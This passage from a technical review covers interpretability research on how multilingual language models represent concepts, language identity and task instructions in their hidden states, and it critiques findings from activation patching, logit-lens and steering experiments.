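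This still doesn't prove that the concept is the same in every language. The model might store a specifically German BOOK and have a separate routine for turning German concepts into Chinese words. To test this, Dumas and colleagues took the state for "book" from five source prompts, in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched in the average. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

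z(BOOK) + [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)] / 5

Averaging the states leaves the concept part intact and blends only the language part. The average raised the probability of 书 ("book"). If concept and language were inseparably mixed, it should instead have disrupted a routine built for one pair of languages. Six other models, including the larger Llama 2 70B and Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual, also did as well or better with the average.

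Dumas and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote. Single words are often ambiguous in ways that differ between languages. Spanish *muñeca*, for example, can mean a doll or a wrist, and German *Puppe* can mean a doll or an insect pupa. Averaging their states would keep the shared meaning "doll" at full strength and halve the strength of "wrist" and "pupa". In a control experiment, averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no improvement, which supports this explanation.

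The five source words included the Chinese one, which is also the correct answer, so some of the improvement could come from copying. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, where they patched averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. For the English and French definitions, none of the source words was in the language of the answer. The definitions were slightly closer to reference definitions than when the state came from a single foreign word, and about as close as with ordinary prompting. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the concept also carries over between tasks.

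These experiments are the best evidence that models have shared content and use it. They don't show that language and concept simply add up. In the notation used earlier for content and manner, with language as the manner, averaging leaves

μ + a(BOOK) + average of b(language) + average of g(BOOK, language)

If the interaction terms g vary independently from one language to the next, averaging five of them shrinks their typical size to 1/√5, or about 45%, of what it was. The average can therefore work well even if g is far from zero in each language. It also includes the mean of the five language parts and anything else the prompts share, such as their layout. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, and they ask how a model represents a word like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single-word equivalent in other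 languages.

### Sums, code and pictures

If the middle layers really represent meaning, the same should hold for other ways of expressing it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps all its kinds of input into one shared space. They borrow the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain combines information from regions specialised for sight, sound and so on. Their basic test is whether

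similarity(text, its translation) > similarity(text, an unrelated text)

One study compared the hidden states of 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between translations sometimes exceeded 0.8. Unrelated sentences also had fairly similar hidden states, so the difference between the two is more informative than the raw figure. Translations were clearly closer than unrelated sentences, but only in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, which has no dominant training language.

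Arithmetic is a purer test of meaning because two sums can have the same value without sharing any numbers. The hidden states for "5+3" were closest to those for "five plus three", but they were also closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. Images were closer to their own captions than to other captions, though the advantage was smaller than for translations. Sounds were also closer to their own labels than to other labels.

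To check that the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states using English words:

- In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the states for two English number words at the plus sign, to make the next number one smaller. In more than 90% of 846 sums at the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to make the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1".
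- In Python, the function call `range(end)` counts up to a number, and `range(0, end)` does the same with an explicit starting point. Adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the opening bracket switched up to 67% of 159 calls to the longer form.
- In pictures with two colours, they replaced the states for one colour with a vector built from the English names of the old and new colours. At the best layer, the model then named the new colour, and the other colour correctly, more than 80% of the time.

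The picture experiment is the most convincing of these, because a vector that only made the word "green" more likely could have disrupted the answer about the other colour too. The sums are weaker evidence than they look, because any model that can add will write "+1" after "4=1+2", regardless of why it wrote the 2.

The experiment most relevant to human languages had the smallest effect. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese reviews and posts using the difference between the model's states for the English words "Good" and "Bad". Steering toward "Good" raised the average sentiment score of the Spanish texts from 0.143 to 0.159, with a standard deviation across runs of about 0.026, and that of the Chinese texts from 0.178 to 0.179. Steering toward "Bad" lowered the scores only to 0.139 for Spanish and 0.161 for Chinese. These are at most slight shifts in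 the intended direction, although Wu and colleagues describe cross-lingual steering as consistently successful.

### Shared grammar and shared circuits

Grammar varies more between languages than the meaning of "book" does, so shared grammatical features would be a stronger sign of abstraction. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes to detect properties such as plural number, gender and past tense. They then estimated how strongly each SAE feature affected each probe and kept the top 32.

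For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of 32, that means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared in the top set of at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama-3 probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 64%.

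These figures describe how the probes use the features, and the model may use them differently. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also used the features to alter the model's translations. Different grammatical concepts can also share features. Masculine gender and singular number had 40.6% of their multilingual features in common, perhaps because many languages mark both with a single ending.

Grammatical gender also shows that a feature shared across languages may represent grammar rather than meaning. French *table* is feminine and German *Tisch* is masculine, and a faithful translation doesn't preserve either word's gender. A model could still use one "feminine" feature for both French and Spanish, because the feature would help it predict agreement.

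Other researchers have traced whole circuits, which are chains of features in which each activates the next on the way to an output. Anthropic did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and according to a summary by the software developer Willison (2025), the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Similar circuits can still have parts specific to one language, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds some, using a related tool that breaks a model's computation into features. A small set of features in the final layers encodes which language is in use, and changing them can suppress one language and substitute another. This fits the idea of a separate output space at the end of the network.

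### From single words to whole sentences

Much of this evidence comes from single words. Wendler et al. and Dumas et al. used mostly concrete nouns, and most of Wu et al.'s interventions inserted the vector for one English word. A noun like "lemon" is an easy case because it has close equivalents in almost every language. Sentences also have structure, emphasis and implications, which are harder to translate.

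Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, worked with whole questions, translated into several languages. They wanted to find the layer at which meaning most outweighs language, and they measured this with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of points fits a given grouping. For each point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Suppose a Swahili question lies at an average distance of 2 from its own translations and 5 from the nearest group with a different meaning. Its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Yang and colleagues calculated the average score twice at each layer, grouping the hidden states by question and then by language. The layer where the score for questions exceeds the score for languages by the most is what they call the semantic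 bottleneck.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the score by question rises towards the middle of the network and then falls, while the score by language falls and then rises. The difference between them is largest at the bottleneck, layer 14 of 32. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, the bottleneck came between about 44% and 68% of the way through the network. This agrees with Wendler and colleagues' three stages, and the method doesn't involve the vocabulary. But some layer will always have the largest difference, so finding a bottleneck doesn't show that information about the language has disappeared there.

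A practical test supports the idea that this layer is special. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden state at the bottleneck, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples, and then trained the model to use the classifier's output. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 13% of one set of harmful Swahili requests, compared with 44% to 57% after ordinary safety training in the same three languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked less well when the classifier read layers nearer the input or the output. Harmfulness can evidently be read at the bottleneck in a form that carries over to a new language, though it is only a small part of what a request means.

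Models also seem to carry out longer reasoning similarly across languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The answers are numerals, which look the same in every language, so the logit lens could not favour English words. Within each model, the correct answer moved up the ranking of likely tokens in much the same way from layer to layer, whatever the problem's language.

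Performance was less equal across languages. Liu and colleagues cut off the models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an answer, then combined the accuracies into one score for how early the right answer emerged. The largest model scored 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Hidden states were also less similar to the English ones for Swahili and Telugu problems than for German or Chinese problems. A model can evidently apply the same sequence of steps to a poorer representation of the problem. The evidence for shared content is strongest for languages with plenty of training text.

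Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied full-sentence translation between English and ten other languages. They looked for the attention heads responsible for two subtasks, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. (The attention step in a layer consists of many heads working in parallel, each of which brings in different information.) They started with a prompt containing five example translations and no instructions, then altered the translations in two ways. In one version, they put the translations into a mixture of other languages, which kept the meaning but hid which language the model should use. In the other, they replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language, so the meanings no longer matched.

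They then ran the model on a spoiled prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts, and measured

Δ = log p(correct token, with the head replaced) − log p(correct token, without)

A large Δ means that the head supplies what the spoiled prompt lacks. For both language and meaning, only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and the two sets were mostly different. In Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the overlap between the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning was 0.13, by the measure Brinkmann and colleagues used for features.

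Lasnier and colleagues next gave the model a sentence with no examples and no hint that it should translate. Adding vectors made from the average outputs of about 1% of the heads in each group was enough to produce translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Using either group alone worked much worse. A vector for preserving meaning taken from one language pair worked about as well for another, except when the model had to write a language it knew poorly, such as Wolof. The vectors for language were specific to the target language, and the one for French favoured tokens such as "French" and "Québec" when passed through the output layer.

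The two vectors are cleanly separated, but both are control signals. Each is an average over many different sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of any one sentence. The vector for preserving meaning amounts to an instruction to write something equivalent to the source, and the source sentence's meaning has to come from elsewhere in the hidden states.

Removing 1% of the model's language heads left it unable to write in the target language when translating out of English, and it mixed several languages within a sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote in English, but the translations got worse. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this difference to training data dominated by English, which makes English the default output unless the language heads override it.

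## Is the shared representation free of English and of language identity?

If a model defaults to English output, the representation it shares between languages may also be closer to English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, conclude that models choose most content words in a space close to English, whatever language they read and write. Wendler and colleagues argue that the space is abstract, though closer to English than to other languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites them as evidence that models reason in English, which is the reading they argued against. A third position is that the answer depends on the method used to read the hidden state, because different methods can indicate different languages for the same state.

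### English words on the way to a French sentence

Wendler and colleagues used tasks with one-word answers, while Schut and colleagues had four newer models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, 720 per model. For each word, Schut and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent appeared in the middle layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. No English equivalents appeared before the grammatical words *du* and *le*.

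English equivalents appeared for 55% of the words that Llama-3.1-70B wrote and 68% of those that Mixtral-8x22B wrote. For Mandarin, the figure ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, whose only listed training language is English. The figures for Dutch, French and German include words spelled the same in English, such as Dutch *water*, which can't show whether the model went through English. English equivalents appeared most often for nouns and verbs.

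Schut and colleagues then tested whether these English-like states affect the output. They used sentences in each language to build steering vectors for topics such as animals, and counted steering as successful when the model's sentence contained the topic word and still made sense. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the shared space were universal, vectors from every language should work equally well.

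That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A topic vector is the difference between sentences about the topic and other sentences. If both sets are in English, whatever all English sentences share cancels out, leaving the topic as the model represents it in English. Models represent well-resourced languages better, as the Swahili mathematics problems showed, so an English vector may be a cleaner estimate of a shared concept. Alternatively, the topic's representation may have an English-specific part that later layers respond to more strongly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

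Another of their experiments fits a shared space quite well. Suppose the hidden states for one fact in two languages are

h("capital of Canada") = Ottawa + English

h("hoofdstad van Canada") = Ottawa + Dutch

A mixture with weight α on the Dutch state and 1 − α on the English one is then

Ottawa + α·Dutch + (1 − α)·English

The fact stays at full strength in every mixture, and only the language changes. When Schut and colleagues put such mixtures into the models, accuracy generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages. The test is easier to pass for names like Ottawa, which English and Dutch spell the same way. The models also tended to answer in English. We would expect a shared fact and a preference for English output if the space is abstract but leans towards English, so this result doesn't favour the view that models think in English.

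### Three readings of the same hidden state

The word counts depend on the logit lens, which can only return vocabulary items. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined how much this matters by applying three instruments to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly.
- The tuned lens first passes the hidden state through a map trained to predict the final layer's state, and then applies the output layer.
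- The geometric probe ignores the vocabulary. At each layer, it describes the hidden states of each language as a Gaussian cloud, with a centre and a spread, and estimates which cloud a new state came from.

With every language equally likely in advance, the geometric probe gives

P(language | h) = density of that language's cloud at h ÷ sum of the densities of all clouds at h

The two lenses need an extra step for ordinary text, where nobody knows the next word in advance. Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the intermediate states and used a separate classifier to identify the language of each continuation.

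One study compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe on exam questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, while the geometric probe and the tuned lens both favoured the language of the question. The difference was especially clear in Llama-3.1-8B between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual base model by test score, all the instruments gave English little probability in the late layers.

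The result depends on the mix of languages in training as well as on the measurement method. In one-word translations with no English on either side, the logit lens still found a lot of English in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and less again in Apertus-8B. The geometric probe, which doesn't use the output layer, also found some English. It assigned many of Aya-23-8B's states to English for a stretch of layers, then to the language of the prompt again. In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, the same probe found the languages clearly separated at nearly every layer, so heavy training on English evidently doesn't have to merge other languages into English.

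A small example shows how the logit lens and the geometric probe can disagree without either being wrong. Let c be the direction for the concept of a flower and f the direction for French, perpendicular and both of length 1. Suppose the output layer's vector for "flower" is c, and its vector for *fleur* is 0.6c + 0.8f. The English word is then the plain label for the concept, while the French word also needs the French component. A middle-layer state of 3c + f gives these scores:

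"flower": 3

*fleur*: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The logit lens returns "flower", although the state has a French component and no English one. A geometric probe that picks up f returns French. If later layers increase the French component from 1 to 2, *fleur* scores 3.4 and overtakes "flower". The logit lens readings then change from English to French, as they did for Wendler and colleagues, even though the model does not translate. The example assumes that English words lie closest to the shared concepts in the output layer. That is plausible for a model trained mostly on English and matches Bayazit and colleagues' explanation that the output layer has a stronger English bias than the hidden states.

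The other two instruments also have biases. Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final state, its output may reflect the language the model will end up using. The geometric probe is trained to identify the language of the input, so it is well suited to finding that language, and it could partly be detecting script or tokenization. It also assigns every state to a language on its list, even if the state belongs to none of them. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding which instrument is right. English tokens in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence that a model translates into English, and a state that the geometric probe classifies as French may still have the same content as its English counterpart.

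### Why translations cluster by language

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude that these features are represented everywhere in the model. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence. At each of the model's 16 layers, they calculated the mean state for each language, called its centroid. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of sentences were nearest to their own language's centroid. If a layer represented only content, a Spanish sentence would be no closer to the Spanish centroid than to the French one. The lowest share for any language at any layer was about 96.5%, and 92% when they repeated the test with TED talks.

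They also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the hidden states, using 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Some of this success comes from differences in script. Thai, the only language in the data written in its script, scored 0.99 or more, while Hindi scored about 0.75 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

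Martins and Dunn tested only one model, with a billion parameters, but a larger model shows a similar pattern. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason about the same English questions in 15 languages. The average hidden states for the languages were separate at every layer they examined, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew and Bulgarian were.

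None of this rules out shared content. Suppose that a hidden state is just the sum of a content part, identical in all languages, and a constant offset for the language. For simplicity, let each state have two numbers, the first for content and the second for language. Content varies between −10 and 10 with an average of 0, and the language number is 0.1 for Spanish and −0.1 for Portuguese. The centroids are then (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). A Spanish sentence with content 7 has these distances:

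to the Spanish centroid: 7

to the Portuguese centroid: √(7² + 0.2²) ≈ 7.003

to its Portuguese translation, at (7, −0.1): 0.2

Every sentence is nearest to its own language's centroid, so the score is 100%, even though a sentence and its translation have almost identical representations. The cosine distance that Martins and Dunn used gives the same result. The score is perfect whenever the offset is perpendicular to the variation in content, no matter how small the offset is. It shows that an offset exists, but not how large it is compared with differences in content. The classifier has the same limitation, since it can separate the languages by the second number alone.

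Martins and Dunn's scores are based on distances to centroids, so they can't establish what Martins and Dunn conclude from them, that a Portuguese sentence is closer to other Portuguese sentences than to its own translation. Yang and colleagues did compare individual texts, using silhouette scores, and found that the texts grouped more by meaning than by language around the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Martins and Dunn accept that these layers may also contain language-neutral concepts.

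The centroids also capture more than language. Martins and Dunn collected 70 short sentences from news sources, all valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and added lead-ins in different languages. At layer 15, every sentence was nearest to the French centroid, even after a Spanish or Portuguese lead-in. Something other than language, perhaps length or subject, must have separated these sentences from the parliamentary ones.

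The idea of a language offset predates current models. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested it on multilingual BERT, an early text encoder, by subtracting each language's average representation from the representations of its sentences. This raised the accuracy of finding a sentence's translation by similarity from 78% to 84%. A linear classifier could still identify the language 85% of the time, down from 96%, so a constant offset accounts for only part of the language information. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) also uses the offset, adding the difference between two languages' averages to translate individual tokens.

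In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) removed from Llama-3.1-8B's states the information that lets a linear classifier tell 12 languages apart. For each language, the part they removed pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence was about, as a constant offset would. In what remained, translations of the same sentence were more alike than different sentences in the same language. But some clustering by language remained for six languages they had not used to fit the method, and the method doesn't remove nonlinear information about language.

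The offset also affects which language the model writes in. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) calculates it as the average state for one language minus the average across languages, using parallel texts so that the content cancels. It then adds the offset to the model's states to steer the output language.

### English at one layer, content at the next

Distances between hidden states don't show which information a model uses, but activation patching can. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model without instruction tuning. They looked for sentences that the model translated well between one pair of languages (for example, from Hindi into English) but badly between another (from Kashmiri into Chinese). Each prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied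 the hidden state at the colon from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time.

The copied state could carry the meaning of the sentence, the choice of output language, or both. To separate these, they compared four inserted vectors, called "donors". The table shows the results for six pairs of directions in which the successful run translated into English. The gains are in chrF++, a score out of 100 for how closely the output matches the English reference translation.

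| Donor | Vector inserted | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | state from the successful run on the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | state from a successful run on another sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | average state over all successful runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean-difference | average successful state minus average failing state, added to the existing state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

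Before layer 15, no donor had much effect. By layer 16, all four switched most of the outputs to English, and whether the donor came from the right sentence made no measurable difference. The inserted vector must therefore supply something the successful runs have in common. The mean-difference result shows that adding one fixed direction is enough.

At layer 17, the matched donor began to outperform the shuffled one, with a gain of 36.1 against 31.8. To check whether this was due to content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs of translation directions in which both directions had the same target language, so a patch couldn't help by changing the language. In this test, the matched donor at layer 17 improved the translations by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made them 2.4 points worse. At layer 16, the two differed by only 0.4 points.

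Qian and Scherrer found a much larger effect on a reading test, using multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. When they patched with the matched donor, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance for four options.

The reading test is weaker evidence for shared content than it appears from these numbers. The patched position comes just before the answer letter, so the donor only has to carry that letter from one run to the other. The patch would work even if the model represented the passage differently in the two languages. The improvement in translation is small, but it requires the donor to carry something about the sentence itself.

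For most other target languages, the output was harder to change and switched later, at around layer 24, if at all. At best, patching changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Replacing the last state may have so little effect because the later layers can still read the target language's name and the five examples at earlier positions.

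Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English built up over several layers, so the first two stages were less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default, meaning that the model moves toward English before it selects the language specified in the prompt. The patching alone doesn't prove this, because the donors in the first table came from prompts that specified English. In further evidence from the logit lens, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22 when the model translated from English into Nynorsk, then fell to 3% near the end. But the logit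 lens tends to overstate the role of English, and here English was also the source language. The early stage also isn't exclusive to English. Qian and Scherrer extend the default to other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and Dumas and colleagues could switch Llama 2's output to Italian at layers 12 to 16.

The order also applies only to the last position in the prompt, the colon. The source sentence's meaning first appears there at layer 17, but the hidden states at the sentence itself may already contain it in earlier layers. So the result doesn't mean that the model selects English before it has processed the sentence.

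### A language signal that sparse features miss

Qian and Scherrer also looked for the switch to English in the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each pair of translation directions, they took the mean-difference vector r and measured how much of it they could rebuild from the 50 most relevant features:

R² = 1 − ‖r − best combination of the 50 features‖² / ‖r‖²

Average R² was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features described the vector worst at the layers where it switched the output to English. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised R² at layer 15 only to 0.54.

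Changing the features directly had no effect on the output language. Qian and Scherrer added features associated with English, removed those associated with the other language, or did both, and 0% to 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. With the matched, mean and mean-difference donors, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English.

Related languages showed the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian. But changing those features did not switch the language, and even using the matched donor switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases.

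The same dictionary was more useful for content. When Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to each sentence from the matched donor, the donor worked better at layer 16 but worse from layer 17 onwards, which agrees with the patching results.

A search through a feature dictionary can therefore miss a language signal that controls the output, so not finding an "English" feature is poor evidence that a representation is free of English. The signal may lie in the part of the hidden state that this dictionary fails to reconstruct, or another dictionary may capture it. The dictionaries for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the hidden states too poorly to settle this.

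### What "English-independent" could mean

The phrase could mean that no English tokens can be decoded from a hidden state. Apertus-8B comes fairly close to meeting this criterion in its later layers, and Llama-2 doesn't. But whether a hidden state meets it also depends on the output layer. In the flower example, 3c + f doesn't meet it because "flower" scores highest, even though nothing in the state is specific to English.

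In a stricter sense, a representation is free of language identity only if nobody can recover the language of the text from it. Llama 3.2 1B fails this test at every layer, and it is hard to see how any model could pass it at every layer, since a model has to continue the text in the right language. Failing is also little evidence of a special connection to English, because a state can encode that a sentence is Portuguese without having one.

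The third meaning is that a change of content has the same causal effect in every language. In the notation used earlier, with a for the content part, b for the language offset and g for their interaction, replacing "lemon" with "book" in a given language changes the state by

a(book) − a(lemon) + g(book, language) − g(lemon, language)

If the interaction g is zero, this change is the same in every language, however large the offset b is. A model with a constant language offset would therefore fail the second test but could still pass the third. Researchers have to check this by intervening, because later layers might respond differently to the same change depending on the language.

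Evidence from existing interventions is mixed. Dumas and colleagues averaged a model's states across several languages, and the averaged states carried simple concepts such as "book" into another language, as the third meaning requires. In Schut and colleagues' experiment, English topic vectors worked better than those from other languages. This suggests that the effect isn't equal across languages, though differences in the quality of the vectors could also explain it.

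Xu and Zhang found that the language a model reasons in affects the content of its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B each open-ended question 15 times and required final answers in English. When the model reasoned in English, 29% of its answers were distinct, compared with an average of 36% for the other languages. Answers tended to vary more when the reasoning language's hidden states lay farther from those of English. If language were only an inert offset, it shouldn't affect which ideas the model comes up with. However, the model wrote out its reasoning, so the difference could come from that text rather than from how its hidden states represent the question.

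The third meaning matters most for a detector of false statements. The detector can ignore a constant offset for French. But if the model represents the same false claim differently in French and English, a detector trained only on English may miss the French version.

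## How are instructions and output habits carried alongside content?

Hidden states carry other control signals besides output language. Given the word "salty", a model may have to supply the opposite, translate it or pick a letter from a list, and may have to answer briefly, in JSON or in the character of a helpful assistant. Researchers have extracted vectors for all of these. Many of the vectors work on new requests, but they often carry traces of the format, language or subject matter of the prompts they came from.

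### Function vectors

A model shown "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty" without being told to give opposites. Researchers can extract a direction from such examples, called a function vector, that makes the model do the same task when they add it to the hidden states of a new prompt. Some researchers build a similar object called a task vector, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses one name for both.

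Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a function vector from one wording works in another. He used a difference of means, taken at the last token of the prompt:

function vector = mean state with examples of the task − mean state without examples

For each of 12 tasks, he wrote eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =", "What is the antonym of {X}?" and "Antonym relation: {X} maps to". Taking a vector from one template and using it in another gives 8 × 7 = 56 combinations per task, or 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models. The table shows accuracy for five tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

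| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

In every model, a vector's accuracy in another template did not measurably depend on whether the two templates had the same style. Its accuracy in its own template was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf concludes that the vectors hold an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

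The test is easier than it looks, though, because every template names the task. A prompt ending in "the antonym is" already specifies the task, so the vector may mainly supply something else from the examples, such as the expectation of an immediate one-word answer. Steering also worked best on tasks the model could already do without it.

Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens didn't show the answer in the model's unsteered states. But in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens showed almost no sign of the answer. In the most striking case, adding a function vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, though the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. In three other combinations, the lens showed the answer but steering failed. When Nadaf passed the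 function vectors themselves through the output layer, they mostly favoured unrelated tokens. This suggests that they encode an instruction like "name the capital", which later layers carry out, rather than an answer like "Canberra".

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the right capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token scores, so a low score for the capital there may only mean that the model was going to write something else first. A small neural network trained to read the states also recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The logit lens is therefore a poor test of whether a steering vector is working, but the experiment doesn't prove that the answer was absent from the states.

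### The same task in another format

Nadaf's templates vary the question but mostly call for the same kind of reply, a word or two. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) also changed the form of the reply in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They presented seven tasks, such as antonyms and plurals, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

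They built function vectors from the attention heads that contribute most to producing the right answer. Like Lasnier and colleagues, they identified these heads by patching average outputs from intact prompts into corrupted ones. They also built concept vectors from the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts with the same task, regardless of format. The two sets of heads were almost entirely different, and in each of the four models their top fives had no heads in common.

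In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that function vectors group by task for open-ended questions in two languages but not for multiple-choice questions.

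Opiełka and colleagues then used the vectors on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English–French translation. When one such prompt ended with "salty", the model gave 49% probability to "sa", the start of a French translation, and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

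| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts carried both the task and the choice of a foreign language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model open a bracket, as it would before choosing a letter. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so the language part may be a general signal to write something other than English.

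These results are compatible with a function vector being a simple sum of a task part and a format part. Suppose the vector has length 1, its format part has squared length 0.9, its task part has squared length 0.1, and the parts for different tasks and formats are all perpendicular. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, and the same task in two formats has a cosine of 0.1. This is close to what Opiełka and colleagues found, even though the task part here is identical in every format. Near-perpendicular vectors for the same task in different formats therefore show that format dominates, but not that the model represents the task differently in each format.

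The concept vectors are better evidence of a task representation that doesn't depend on format. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for their similarity across formats, so that similarity is partly built in, but the steering test used new prompts. However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already contained but could not start one, so the signal that starts the task seems to be the one tied to format. A concept vector also represents only the relation, such as "opposite of", so the meaning of the input word, such as "salty", has to come from the prompt.

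### Directions for JSON, brevity and forbidden words

Written instructions have their own directions in the model's hidden states. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction, such as "Format the output as JSON". They took the hidden state at the last token of each version, averaged the differences over many requests, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. Pairing cancels out the subject of the request, at least where the instruction has the same effect on every request.

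For format instructions, they added c·u to the state x at every token position, with

c = average of (state · u) over prompts with the instruction − x · u

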